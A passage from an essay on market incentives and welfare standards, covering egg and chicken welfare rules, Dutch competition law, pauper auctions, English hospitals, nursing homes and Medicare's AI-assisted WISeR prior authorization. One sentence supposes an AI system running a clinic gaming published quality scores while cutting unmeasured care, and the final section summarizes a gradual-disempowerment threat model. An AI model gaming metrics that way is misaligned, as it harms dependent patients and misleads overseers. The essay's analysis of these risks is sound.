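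The remaining challenge to the pork rule in California's Proposition 12 concerns an exemption for sales made at federally inspected meat plants in the state. Of the country's 1,118 federally inspected pork plants, 34 are in California. Triumph Foods, a Missouri packer with no plant in California, argues that the exemption favors companies that have one. In July a federal court dismissed most of Triumph's claims but let this one continue, finding that the Supreme Court's decision did not rule it out.

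Triumph has asked the court to strike down the whole law. A court in Massachusetts found the same exemption unconstitutional but removed only that exemption, rejecting Triumph's argument that federal meat inspection law overrides the rest. If the court in California does the same, the state will have a stricter law than its voters approved.

### The EU tries again

In the EU, 135.2 million hens, or 34.5 percent of the flock, still lived in enriched cages in 2025. After nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition to end cages for farm animals, the Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. On November 25, 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken its duty to the petitioners by failing to give them a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026).

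In its livestock strategy, published in July, the Commission had already promised proposals for hens and broilers by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027. It gave no date for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail. The pig proposal is meant to replace crates with pens. Olga Kikou, a campaigner, says that more than 90 percent of sows in the EU give birth in crates.

FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft of the poultry rules that the European Commission is expected to present on December 9. New and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect. Existing farms would have 12 years, so they could have until 2040. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks after five years, or ten for hatcheries that export chicks.

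The Commission provisionally estimates that these changes together would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg and 0.53 percent to the shop price. If the cost is an average over all eggs, farms that still use cages would pay considerably more, because about two-thirds of hens already live outside cages.

The draft also includes comparable welfare requirements for imported poultry products. About nine in ten imported eggs and egg products come from caged hens, and the value of egg imports rose from around €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025, according to *EU Egg Imports* (2026) by Animal Policy International, which campaigns for such import rules. Higher egg prices account for some of the increase, and the EU lifted tariffs on Ukrainian eggs in 2022. The group estimates that at least nine million caged hens supply these imports, only about 2 percent of the size of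 the EU's own flock. But a cage ban would raise costs on European farms, and imports could grow much further without a matching rule for imported eggs.

Almost a quarter of those nine million hens lay eggs for liquid or dried products, which food companies use in cakes, sauces and pasta. Shoppers can't tell how these hens lived, so Animal Policy International wants the import rules to cover processed eggs explicitly. If the rules cover only eggs in their shells, food companies could keep buying from caged flocks abroad.

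Import rules like these may be easier to defend at the WTO than Rooker thought in 1999. In 2014 the WTO's appeals body accepted that public moral concern about animal welfare could justify the EU's ban on seal products. But as with California's meat plants, an exemption was harder to defend than the standard, and the EU lost part of the case because of how it applied an exception for seals hunted by Inuit communities.

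British egg farmers may again have to meet a higher standard before their European competitors. The government has proposed ending enriched cages by January 2032, up to eight years before the EU. Cheaper imports could undercut British farmers unless Britain applies equivalent restrictions to foreign eggs, according to a report covered in FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026).

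## Company pledges, labels and agreements between competitors

Companies that sell food can also set standards. A restaurant chain can refuse eggs from caged hens without waiting for a law, and its rule applies to every farm that supplies it, in any state or country. But its rivals can still buy the cheaper eggs. Some firms accept that risk and make a public promise. Others charge more for a labeled product or agree with their rivals to raise standards together.

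### Cage-free eggs

In 2015 and 2016, under pressure from campaigners, many of the largest American food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by 2025. The share of hens living outside cages rose from 12.9 percent in 2017 to 24 percent at the end of 2021 (Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*) and was about 48 percent by May 2026 (Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*).

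State laws account for part of the increase. Informa Markets, reporting on government research, expected sales bans to affect nearly a quarter of Americans by 2026, but the cage-free share is about twice that. Organic hens must also live outside cages, but USDA (2026) counted only 21.9 million of them in July, about 7 percent of the flock. Pledges probably explain a good part of the rest, though some shoppers would have bought cage-free eggs anyway.

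McDonald's finished switching its American restaurants to cage-free eggs by early 2024, ahead of its deadline. Grocers sell more than half of the country's eggs, but several are behind on their pledges, including Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, according to 112.ua's *Why US Supermarkets Are Delaying the Cage-Free Egg Revolution*, a summary of a Vox report. A restaurant chooses which eggs go into its breakfast sandwiches, and few customers ask about them, but a grocer usually sells both cage-free and conventional eggs, and if it drops the cheaper carton, shoppers can buy it at another store.

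PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) argues that hens have benefited only minimally from cage-free housing because of crowding, poor building design and huge flocks. PETA opposes all egg farming, so it isn't a neutral source, but a promise to remove cages does leave companies free to cut costs on everything else in the barn.

### The Better Chicken Commitment

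Animal welfare groups launched the Better Chicken Commitment in 2017. Companies that sign it promise to buy slower-growing breeds and limit crowding to 30 kilograms of chicken per square meter. The British standard is 39 kilograms, according to the forum post *KFC, Nando’s, Wagamama and Burger King drop pledge to improve*.

KFC signed the Better Chicken Commitment in 2019, Nando's in 2020 and Burger King in 2021, all with a deadline at the end of 2026. In February 2026 these three and five other British restaurant groups, which together run 18 brands, left the commitment (Ryan (2026), *18 major hospitality brands step back from Better Chicken Commitment*). They joined an industry plan, the Sustainable Chicken Forum, that doesn't require slower-growing birds. Their trade body said the plan would help them cut emissions and meet rising demand (eFeedLink's *Major restaurant chains in UK end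 commitment to better chicken sourcing standards* (2026)). Campaigners were offering extensions to companies that needed more time, according to Public Sector Catering's *NGOs call out companies backtracking Better Chicken Commitments*.

About 110 commitments affecting Britain remain, but that number doesn't measure how many birds have benefited. The Humane League UK concedes in *THL UK’s reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum* that progress on breed had been minimal even before the companies left. It also says in *Chickens Deserve Better* that KFC, Nando's and Burger King had done nothing to change the breed of their birds.

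### Why the egg pledges went further

The extra cost of production doesn't explain the difference, because it is similar for cage-free eggs and the chicken commitment. In 2015 the economists William Matthews and Daniel Sumner compared types of housing on an American egg farm and found that cage-free eggs cost 36 percent more to produce than eggs from ordinary cages. The consultancy ADAS estimated that the European version of the chicken commitment would add 37.5 percent to the cost of a kilogram of meat, though the poultry industry commissioned that study, so the figure may be high.

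The increase matters more to some companies than to others. If a caged egg costs 8 cents to produce, a cage-free one costs about 3 cents more, which a hotel or bakery will hardly notice. KFC and Nando's sell chicken, so the same percentage increase applies to their main ingredient.

Slower-growing birds also occupy barns for days longer, and a barn stocked at 30 kilograms per square meter instead of 39 holds 23 percent less chicken at any one time. A chain that expects to sell more chicken would need suppliers to build many more barns. Egg farmers had to build too, but laws in several states guaranteed them customers for cage-free eggs, while no comparable law required slower-growing chickens.

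Campaigners could also check an egg pledge more easily than a pledge about chicken breeds. A hen is either in a cage or not, and egg cartons are usually labelled accordingly, but campaigners can't identify a chicken's breed by looking at fried chicken.

### What shoppers say and what they buy

Buyers cannot see how farm animals were treated, so labels are meant to show them which animals received better care. In the Netherlands, the Dutch Society for the Protection of Animals awards one to three stars under its Beter Leven ("Better Life") label. One-star chickens belong to a slower-growing breed, live for 56 days instead of 40 and have a covered outdoor area.

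Shoppers buy less higher-welfare chicken than their survey answers suggest they would. In 2014 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, had 1,603 people choose repeatedly between pairs of chicken products that differed in price and in how the birds had lived. From these choices, Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014), in *Economische effecten van ‘Kip van Morgen’*, calculated that the average person would pay €11.99 a kilo more for breast fillet with one Beter Leven star than for regular fillet. Shops charged only about €3 more, so if the estimate had been right, most people should have been buying the one-star fillet. But chicken with any Beter Leven or organic label made up 11 percent of the fresh chicken that supermarkets sold that year.

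The answer also depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked the same people directly for the most they would pay, they gave an average premium of only about €1.72 a kilo for one-star fillet. This lower figure was less than the shops were charging, so it fits the sales figures much better.

Yet respondents would pay €1.50 a kilo more for a product if many other people bought it too, which may help explain why people hold back. One shopper who buys higher-welfare chicken changes almost nothing for the country's birds, and some people may be willing to pay only as part of a larger effort. The economist Roman Inderst and co-authors, who analyzed the same data, argue that people can become willing to pay more for a new standard as it spreads, which puts the first company to adopt it at a disadvantage.

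In many countries, labeled slow-growing chicken stays at 5 to 10 percent of sales when shops stock it next to regular chicken (Resource, *Ban on cut-price chicken may lead to successful food transition*, 2021). Labeled products gained a much larger share once Dutch supermarkets began removing the unlabeled alternative. By 2024, products with a sustainability label made up 46 percent of Dutch spending on meat and 64 percent of spending on eggs (*Monitor Duurzaam Voedsel 2024*). Sales under Beter Leven, the largest of these labels for meat, grew by 4.3 percent, or €176 million, in 2025 (Vakblad Voedingsindustrie, *Share of quality labels in retail rises to 25.4%*), which implies a total of about €4.3 billion.

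More stars on a welfare label don't always mean much better welfare. Wageningen University & Research's *Animal welfare and the market* estimates that one-star chicken costs the farmer 44 percent extra and organic chicken, which has three stars, 193 percent extra. Experts who scored the systems found the largest gain in the move from regular to one-star chicken. They scored the two higher levels slightly below one star, partly because birds that go outside face other risks. The scores may give too little weight to sunlight and freedom to roam.

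Farmers also need the premium to last. From 2021 to 2023, 43 percent of one-star pig farms lost money, compared with 65 percent of farms without a label (*Agro-Nutri Monitor 2025* (2025)). But some chicken farmers complain in Pluimveeweb's *Vooral supermarkten worden beter van omschakeling naar Beter Leven kip* that buyers offered good prices at first and pushed them down once everyone had joined, much as on Cochrane's treadmill.

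### Germany's levy

A levy funds better conditions for farm animals without relying on shoppers to choose higher-welfare products. Suppose every participating shop pays 1 into a fund for each crate of chicken it sells, whatever the birds' conditions, and better conditions cost the farmer an extra 4 per crate. A hundred crates raise 100, enough to cover the extra cost for 25 of them. No participating shop can undercut another by refusing to pay, and the farmer gets the money even if shoppers never hear about the levy.

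Under Germany's Initiative Tierwohl ("animal welfare initiative"), which began in 2015, large retailers paid 4 cents into a fund for every kilo of pork and poultry they sold. The fund paid farmers who did more than the law required, such as giving pigs 10 percent more space. So many pig farmers applied that the money ran out and some had to wait. The retailers raised the levy to 6.25 cents in 2018. The scheme came to cover most German broilers, partly because its requirements were low, and farmers could keep using fast-growing breeds.

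The scheme was also an agreement between competitors. Germany's cartel office tolerated a uniform payment to farmers while the scheme was starting, but later pressed for the payment to become a recommendation.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In the late 2000s, Dutch supermarkets introduced Volwaard, a slower-growing chicken that became the first to earn a Beter Leven star. Most shoppers still bought regular chicken, even though Volwaard cost only a little more (Saatkamp, Vissers and colleagues, 2019, *Transition from Conventional Broiler Meat to Meat from Production Concepts*).

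In February 2013 Dutch supermarkets, farmers and processors agreed that by 2020 every supermarket would sell only chicken that met a minimum standard, which they called the *Chicken of Tomorrow*. The birds would be of a slower-growing breed and live 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square meter instead of 21. They would have six hours of unbroken darkness a day and some grain or straw to peck at. The agreement did not fix prices, but supermarkets sold 95 percent of the country's fresh chicken, so shoppers would have had almost nowhere else to buy the cheaper, regular kind.

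Dutch and EU law forbid agreements that restrict competition unless they pass four tests (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018, *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law*). An agreement must improve production or distribution, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, be necessary to achieve that benefit, and leave enough competition in the market.

To apply the second test, ACM's economists compared what the standard would cost consumers with what it was worth to them. The standard added 22.2 cents to the cost of a kilo of live chicken. They assigned all of that cost to breast fillet sold in supermarkets. Because fillet is only 16 percent of a bird's live weight, the added cost came to €1.46 per kilo of fillet.

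The value came mostly from the choice experiment, which implied that shoppers would pay 4.6 cents a kilo for each extra day of a chicken's life and 22.4 cents a kilo for each bird fewer per square meter. Five more days and two fewer birds come to about 68 cents a kilo.

| Effect of the agreement | Euros per kilo of fillet |
|---|---|
| Value to shoppers of better animal welfare | +0.68 |
| Less ammonia and dust | +0.14 |
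| Public health | 0 |
| Extra cost | −1.46 |
| Net effect on consumers | −0.64 |

The health benefit was zero because farms had already cut antibiotic use below the agreement's target. Other ways of analyzing the survey gave losses between €0.40 and €1.07.

In January 2015 ACM announced that the agreement broke competition law. In *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, its chairman, Chris Fonteijn, said joint arrangements weren't necessary because consumers would pay for better chicken if they knew how farmers had produced it. ACM cited the €11.99 figure as a sign that supermarkets were missing an opportunity, but the shops' actual sales should have made it more skeptical of that figure.

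Peter van Horne, the economist who had calculated the €1.46, objected to how ACM used it (Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*). He said it was the supermarkets' extra cost, which they might not pass on in full. They could also spread it over legs and wings, and over the whole carcass it would be about 32 cents a kilo. But the Dutch export many of the parts they don't eat, and foreign buyers pay no premium for those, so the price of fillet would probably have had to cover more than its share of the cost.

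Van Horne also doubted that shoppers knew enough to judge the improvement. The experts ACM consulted expected only a slight improvement. According to Wageningen University & Research, later measurements on farms showed that birds raised to Chicken of Tomorrow standards fared better on average than regular broilers.

### What the supermarkets did

The supermarkets dropped regular chicken anyway, after the campaign group Wakker Dier had spent years attacking them for selling *plofkip*, or "exploding chicken." In 2014 the two largest chains, Albert Heijn and Jumbo, each replaced it with their own slower-growing chicken, and the others followed. ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en ‘Kip van Morgen’* (2020) found that nearly all fresh supermarket chicken met the blocked standard, and much exceeded it. Jumbo's basic chickens were kept at 13.5 per square meter.

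Saatkamp and colleagues report that the average shop price rose from €4.08 to €4.98 a kilo, yet people bought almost as much as before, at 347 million kilos a year, down from 348 million. People who had chosen not to buy Volwaard chicken now paid more for a similar bird because the cheaper one was no longer sold.

ACM took this as evidence that the agreement had been unnecessary, and in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* it argued that competition can raise standards. That is partly right, since the chains competed over their reputations. But Albert Heijn and Jumbo made their first moves after every chain had publicly committed to the same goal and before ACM announced its objection, so each could expect the others to follow. ACM acknowledged that the chains may have kept to the spirit of the agreement, and that it couldn't know whether approval would have brought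 faster progress.

The Dutch market was also unusually easy to change. About five buyers controlled roughly 90 percent of fresh meat sales, so a campaign could focus on them. The values of Albert Heijn's owner, Ahold Delhaize, are probably not the main reason for the change, since its American grocers are behind on cage-free eggs.

The change applied only to fresh meat sold in shops. In 2020, around two-thirds of Dutch broilers were still fast-growing breeds, raised for export and catering.

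### Whose benefit counts

ACM counted a chicken's suffering only to the extent that shoppers would pay to prevent it. For dust, it used a standard estimate of the harm to health, nature and buildings instead of asking shoppers what clean air was worth to them, but there was no such estimate for the chickens' suffering. Competition law protects buyers, and the European Commission's position was that benefits had to reach the people who use the product, so gains to society as a whole didn't count.

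The same rule could block an agreement that protects people. If the clinic contractors in the imagined region agreed to always employ at least a certain number of nurses, the government, as the buyer, would pay more. An authority that considered only the buyer's interest might forbid the agreement, however much the residents gained.

There are good reasons to be suspicious of such agreements. Companies that meet to discuss floor space can also discuss prices, as buyers accused American chicken companies of doing. Competitors may also agree on a standard low enough to suit them all and then advertise it as progress, which is roughly how Wakker Dier saw the Chicken of Tomorrow. A campaigner called the British restaurants that left the Better Chicken Commitment a "cartel of cruelty." They had acted together, so none of them had to face the criticism alone.

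European law has since become more permissive. Since December 2021 it has exempted agreements involving farmers that set animal welfare standards above the legal minimum, if any restriction of competition is indispensable to the standard. Such agreements no longer have to leave consumers better off. An agreement like the Chicken of Tomorrow would have a much better chance of being allowed today.

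However, companies may fail to keep an agreement even when they are permitted to make it. In 2013 the Dutch supermarkets also agreed that all the fresh pork they sold from 2016 would have at least one Beter Leven star. Ten years after that deadline, only Albert Heijn and Hoogvliet fully comply, according to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Pork without a welfare label still available* (2026).

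## Dependent people in competitive care markets

Unlike a supermarket buying chicken, a government that pays for a hospital or nursing home bed is buying the care itself, so it could refuse to pay for bad care. But the officials, insurers and family doctors who choose the provider can often see the price more easily than how the patient is doing.

### Pauper auctions in New England

For much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many New England towns placed their poor with whoever would keep them for the least public money. The law forbade towns to let needy families starve. Colby College's *Radio Script #1223* describes how Waterville, Maine, met this duty until nearly the middle of the nineteenth century. The town meeting heard the name of each man who could not support his family, along with the number and ages of the family members. The men at the meeting then bid the weekly sum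 they would accept to take the family into their homes.

In 1791 Captain John Roundy took in a Mrs. Burr for five shillings a week, according to a town history reposted by Family Findings. The town paid him in wheat valued at five shillings a bushel, so he received one bushel a week.

The host could also put the pauper to work. According to Primary Research, a local history site, the host had to bring back runaway paupers at his own expense, and the town paid for the doctor or the funeral if a pauper fell ill or died.

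These terms favored hosts who spent little. Suppose decent food and housing for a widow cost a dollar a week, and her housework is worth 40 cents. A host who plans to provide this has to ask the town for at least 60 cents. One who plans to spend only 70 cents on her can ask for 30. If hunger makes her ill, he loses some housework, but the town pays the doctor.

Nobody kept death rates for auctioned paupers, so the evidence on their treatment comes from town accounts, individual stories and official inquiries. In 1821 a committee of the Massachusetts legislature under Josiah Quincy listed letting the poor out to the lowest bidder as one of four methods towns used to support them. The practice typically broke up families, according to Old Sturbridge Village's *Historical Background on the Poor and Poor Relief* (2018). In 1824 New York's secretary of state, John Yates, reported that keepers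 often treated these paupers with barbarity and neglect. According to the Library of America's introduction to Sarah Orne Jewett's "The Town Poor", there were few safeguards, but some hosts grew fond of their lodgers and kept them for years.

Neighbors in a small town could presumably see whether a widow was thin or badly dressed. But their taxes paid for her support, and placing her with a better host would have cost them more.

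Cruelty was only one reason the auctions ended. Quincy's committee thought an almshouse where the inmates worked would be the cheapest way to keep the poor. Some towns began giving all their paupers to one contractor for a year, which in effect created private poorhouses. Others built poor farms. By the Civil War, poorhouses had spread to most of the settled parts of the country, according to *Poorhouses and the Origins of the Public Old Age Home*, though auctions survived in places until late in the century. Many poorhouses were grim too. They ended the bidding between hosts, but taxpayers remained as reluctant to pay as before.

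### English hospitals when buyers negotiated the price

Economists have much better evidence on hospitals in England, where the government has tried two kinds of competition. Under both, treatment in the National Health Service (NHS) is free to patients. The first kind began in 1991, when the government gave budgets to local health authorities and some family doctors, who bought hospital care for their patients and could bargain over the price. These doctors could invest any savings in their own practices. Patients had little choice of family doctor, and almost nobody outside a hospital knew how good its treatment was.

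*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) compared heart attack deaths at hospitals with many nearby rivals and hospitals with few. It measured competition by how far patients would have to travel to reach other hospitals. Counting where patients actually went would have been misleading, because a good hospital draws patients away from its rivals and so appears to face less competition.

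Hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates, even after economists accounted for differences in patients and hospital size. The difference between areas with a lot of competition and areas with fairly little was small, about a fifth of the usual variation in death rates between hospitals. Competition might not be the cause, since inner cities have the most hospitals and also poorer, sicker residents, and statistical controls may not fully capture how sick they are.

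*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), a follow-up study of hospitals from 1991 to 1999, partly addressed that problem by using changes in policy. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and discouraged it after 1997. If poverty alone explained the extra deaths, they should not have risen and fallen with the policy. The version published in 2008 again linked competition to more heart attack deaths, but also to shorter waiting times. Buyers could see waiting times but not death rates, so hospitals apparently shortened waits to win contracts and let heart attack care get worse.

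### English hospitals at fixed prices

In 2006 the government set a price for nearly every procedure, so hospitals could no longer win patients by being cheaper. It also required family doctors to offer each patient who needed planned treatment a choice of five hospitals. A booking system showed waiting times, and from 2007 a website added death and infection rates.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, measured how death rates changed at about 160 hospitals after the reform. They subtracted the change at hospitals with few rivals from the change at hospitals with many, which cancels out anything that improved care equally across the country, such as a new drug.

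Before 2006, heart attack patients were more likely to die in areas with more competition, as the earlier studies had found, but after 2006 they were less likely to. In the version published in 2013, a 10 percent fall in market concentration, which is higher when fewer hospitals share the patients, was associated with a fall of about 3 percent in heart attack deaths. Patients also went home sooner, and treating them cost no more. Zack Cooper and colleagues also found in 2011 that heart attack death rates fell faster after the reform where hospitals had more competitors.

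Allyson Pollock and colleagues criticized Cooper's study in *The Lancet* that year. People having heart attacks don't compare hospitals, because an ambulance takes them to one. Critics asked how giving people awaiting hip operations a choice of hospital could save heart attack patients. They suspected that something else had improved in the cities at the same time, such as access to procedures that reopen blocked arteries becoming faster.

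One explanation is that hospitals competing for hip patients became better run, which helped everyone they treated. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this idea using the fact that British governments avoid closing hospitals in districts where they expect a tight election. Those districts therefore have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Hospitals that had more rivals for this reason were better managed, and fewer of their heart attack patients died.

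The evidence on patients who could choose their hospital is less favorable. Giuseppe Moscelli and colleagues found in 2021 that after the reform, hospitals facing more competition had more emergency readmissions following hip and knee replacements, but they found no clear effect for heart bypass surgery. The fixed price may have covered the cost of some treatments but not others. Where it was too low, a hospital would lose money on each extra patient it attracted by providing good care.

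### Private equity in nursing homes

Nursing home residents are more dependent than most hospital patients because many stay for months or years and some have no visitors. In the United States, public programs pay for most residents at rates the government sets, so an owner who wants more profit has to cut costs, fill more beds or bill for more services.

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Atul Gupta and colleagues studied what happened after such firms bought about 1,700 American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. They compared each home before and after its sale, and against homes that private equity firms had not bought.

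That comparison is flawed because the new owners also changed which patients they admitted. Patients at the purchased homes were healthier on average after the sale, so a simple count of deaths would make the new owners look better than they were. The economists used distance to address this problem. People usually go to a nursing home near where they live, and whether the closest one was owned by private equity should have had little to do with how ill they were.

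By this method, going to a nursing home owned by a private equity firm raised the death rate of short-stay Medicare patients by 11 percent, counting deaths up to 90 days after they left. In an earlier version of the study, from 2021, the increase was 10 percent, or about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years. In that version, nursing assistants at these homes worked about 3 percent fewer hours per resident, patients were 50 percent more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, and the public paid 11 percent more per patient. The homes also spent more on interest, rent and fees to their owners.

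A 3 percent cut in nursing assistants' time seems too small to explain all those deaths, so sedation, missed treatment or some unmeasured factor probably contributed. The estimate applies only to patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance. The published version is more cautious than the first and concludes that a subset of patients was harmed.

Ashvin Gandhi and colleagues found that after a private equity purchase, nursing homes with many local competitors added nursing staff, while those with few competitors cut it. They argue that private equity owners respond more strongly than other owners to market incentives. The study measured staffing, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding on deaths, but it suggests that the effect of private equity ownership depends on whether residents can go elsewhere.

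In a 2019 study of Pennsylvania nursing homes, Martin Hackmann estimated that if Medicaid, the public program that pays for most long-stay residents, raised its rates by 10 percent, homes would employ about 9 percent more skilled nurses per resident. He also estimated that policies to increase competition would raise that number only slightly.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older and some who are disabled. Traditional Medicare rarely required *prior authorization*, which means approval before a doctor treats a patient. In January 2026, a pilot program called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began requiring it in six states for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and a surgery for spinal fractures. The pilot should run until the end of 2031.

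In each state, one technology company uses AI to help handle the requests. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a service, and nothing when they approve one. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the program, explains the calculation in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The agency starts with the average cost of the service in the region, subtracts a discount for refusals that would have happened anyway, multiplies the rest by the company's share, and adjusts the result for quality. The share can be as much as 20 percent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the program. If a service costs $1,000 on average and the discount is 3 percent, a refusal would earn the company up to $194 before the quality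 adjustment.

CMS included several safeguards:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and ask to discuss it with a clinician.
- A company gets only one payment for refusing the same patient the same service within 120 days.
- It loses that payment if the doctor or patient later gets the refusal overturned.
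- CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or end the contract.

These rules make a wrong refusal unprofitable only if somebody challenges it. Otherwise the insurer saves as much as it would from a correct one. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, patients and doctors appealed only about 12 percent of refusals in 2023, according to federal data, but won more than 80 percent of those appeals.

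The quality adjustment is also weak. Contract records that EFF obtained by suing the government show that low scores reduce a company's payments by 5 to 10 percent. A company could make up for a 10 percent cut by refusing about 11 percent more requests, if those refusals stood and CMS did not take stronger action.

### The agency's case for reviewing care

CMS has a serious argument for the program. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide treatment that patients don't need. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unneeded treatment can also be dangerous, and the RFA cites a study estimating that care from providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many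 as 6,700 early deaths.

An earlier Medicare program that required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides reduced spending, and evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is good evidence that reviews can save money without hurting patients, but Medicare usually covers its reviewers' costs rather than paying them a share of the savings.

The likely savings also come from different services than the ones most of the patients need. Skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover chronic wounds, account for the vast majority of spending on the services in the program, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. That spending has soared largely because prices rose. But in Washington state, skin substitutes made up less than 1 percent of requests, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide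 for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026), a background paper that argues for repeal. Most of the patients waiting there needed treatment for chronic pain or incontinence.

### The first year of WISeR

Companies were supposed to answer requests within three days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. A patient named Edgerly waited more than seven weeks for a back injection that Medicare had previously covered without significant delays, according to a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. The company refused the injection and then approved it on appeal, and Edgerly could not leave the house during the wait.

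Refusal rates differed widely. EFF records show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, had told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was. Innovaccer would have earned nothing from those approvals, so at least some of the trouble came from the rushed launch rather than the pursuit of profit.

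Doctors suspect the AI of making mistakes. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (KFF Health News, 2026), James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the company refused the surgery because of numbness. The head of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any such AI errors. Nobody has published figures that separate the software's mistakes from the reviewers'. The payment terms would reward refusals even if humans did all the work, but software makes it cheaper to review and refuse large numbers of requests.

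Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing letters or questionable patterns of refusals. Those that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, as Hanson reported in Newsweek's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Hanson adds that the letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed. The program is too new for anyone to know its effect on health, and the complaints come mainly from people with a reason to complain.

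In May, Congress's auditors concluded in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the program was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on December 11, so opponents may try again in the next spending bill.

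A private Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed sum per member and keeps what it doesn't spend, so it can profit by refusing care. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating its reviews over the same period. Patients' families have sued it, alleging that an algorithm overrode doctors' judgment. The company says the tool does not make coverage decisions. Members can change plans once a year, which doesn't help a patient who needs a rehabilitation bed this week.

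### Where competition helped and where it did harm

| | How the payer set the price | What outsiders could see | Who could move the person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauper auctions | Lowest bid | Daily life, to neighbors who paid the tax | The town | Divided families, reports of neglect |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Negotiation | Mainly waiting times | Budget holders | More heart attack deaths with competition |
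| English hospitals after 2006 | Fixed | Waiting times, later death rates | Patients, with their doctors | Fewer heart attack deaths, mixed results for planned surgery |
| Private equity nursing homes | Mostly fixed | Inspections, star ratings from 2008 | Residents or families, often in a hurry | More deaths for some patients, staffing varied with competition |
| WISeR | Share of savings from refusals | Audits, some records released after a lawsuit | Nobody, within the state | Delays and refusals, health effects unknown |

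The English comparison is the most informative because the country, the hospitals and the illness stayed the same. But the government fixed prices, published information and gave patients a choice at nearly the same time, so the studies can't show how much each change contributed.

The nursing home evidence suggests that a fixed price is not enough. It keeps suppliers from undercutting one another the way the chicken firms do in the worked example, but an owner can still cut nursing hours and keep the money. Hackmann's result implies that the price also has to be high enough to make another resident worth attracting. Even then, a supplier paid the same amount for every resident has a reason to avoid people who are expensive to look after.

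Publishing information on quality helps only with the aspects of care it covers, as English waiting times in the 1990s suggest. An AI system that manages a clinic could presumably learn quickly to improve each published score and save money on everything else.

What the person making the choice stands to gain also matters. English family doctors helped decide where patients went under both systems, but only the budget holders of the 1990s could gain by choosing a cheaper hospital. After 2006 the government paid family doctors to make sure patients knew they had a choice. WISeR gives the decision to a company that profits from refusing, and the patient can't pick another reviewer. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who needs regular injections for back pain, told KFF Health News he might drive to Kansas to avoid the program.

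In the imagined region, a resident with dementia could not drive to Kansas. A fixed fee would protect that resident's nursing care only if a relative or advocate could move the resident, and the fee, to another clinic. The relative or advocate should not receive any of the money a cheaper clinic saved.

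## What keeps resources flowing to people whose work is not needed

In the imagined region, letting a relative move a resident to a better clinic doesn't help if the government stops paying the fee. Governments today have practical reasons to keep paying, since nearly everyone they support has worked, will work or has family who work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation would weaken those reasons, in a process they call *gradual disempowerment*. Without any rebellion by AI systems, firms and governments replace people job by job because machines do the work better or more cheaply, and organizations that refuse lose ground to those that automate.

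### What people gain from being needed

A hospital that needs nurses has to pay them enough to stay. The nurses then spend their wages, and other firms compete to sell them food and homes. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output. But firms may not always need ordinary customers, because they could also sell to other firms, governments or a few rich owners. If households had little to spend, a builder might earn more from data centers than from apartments.

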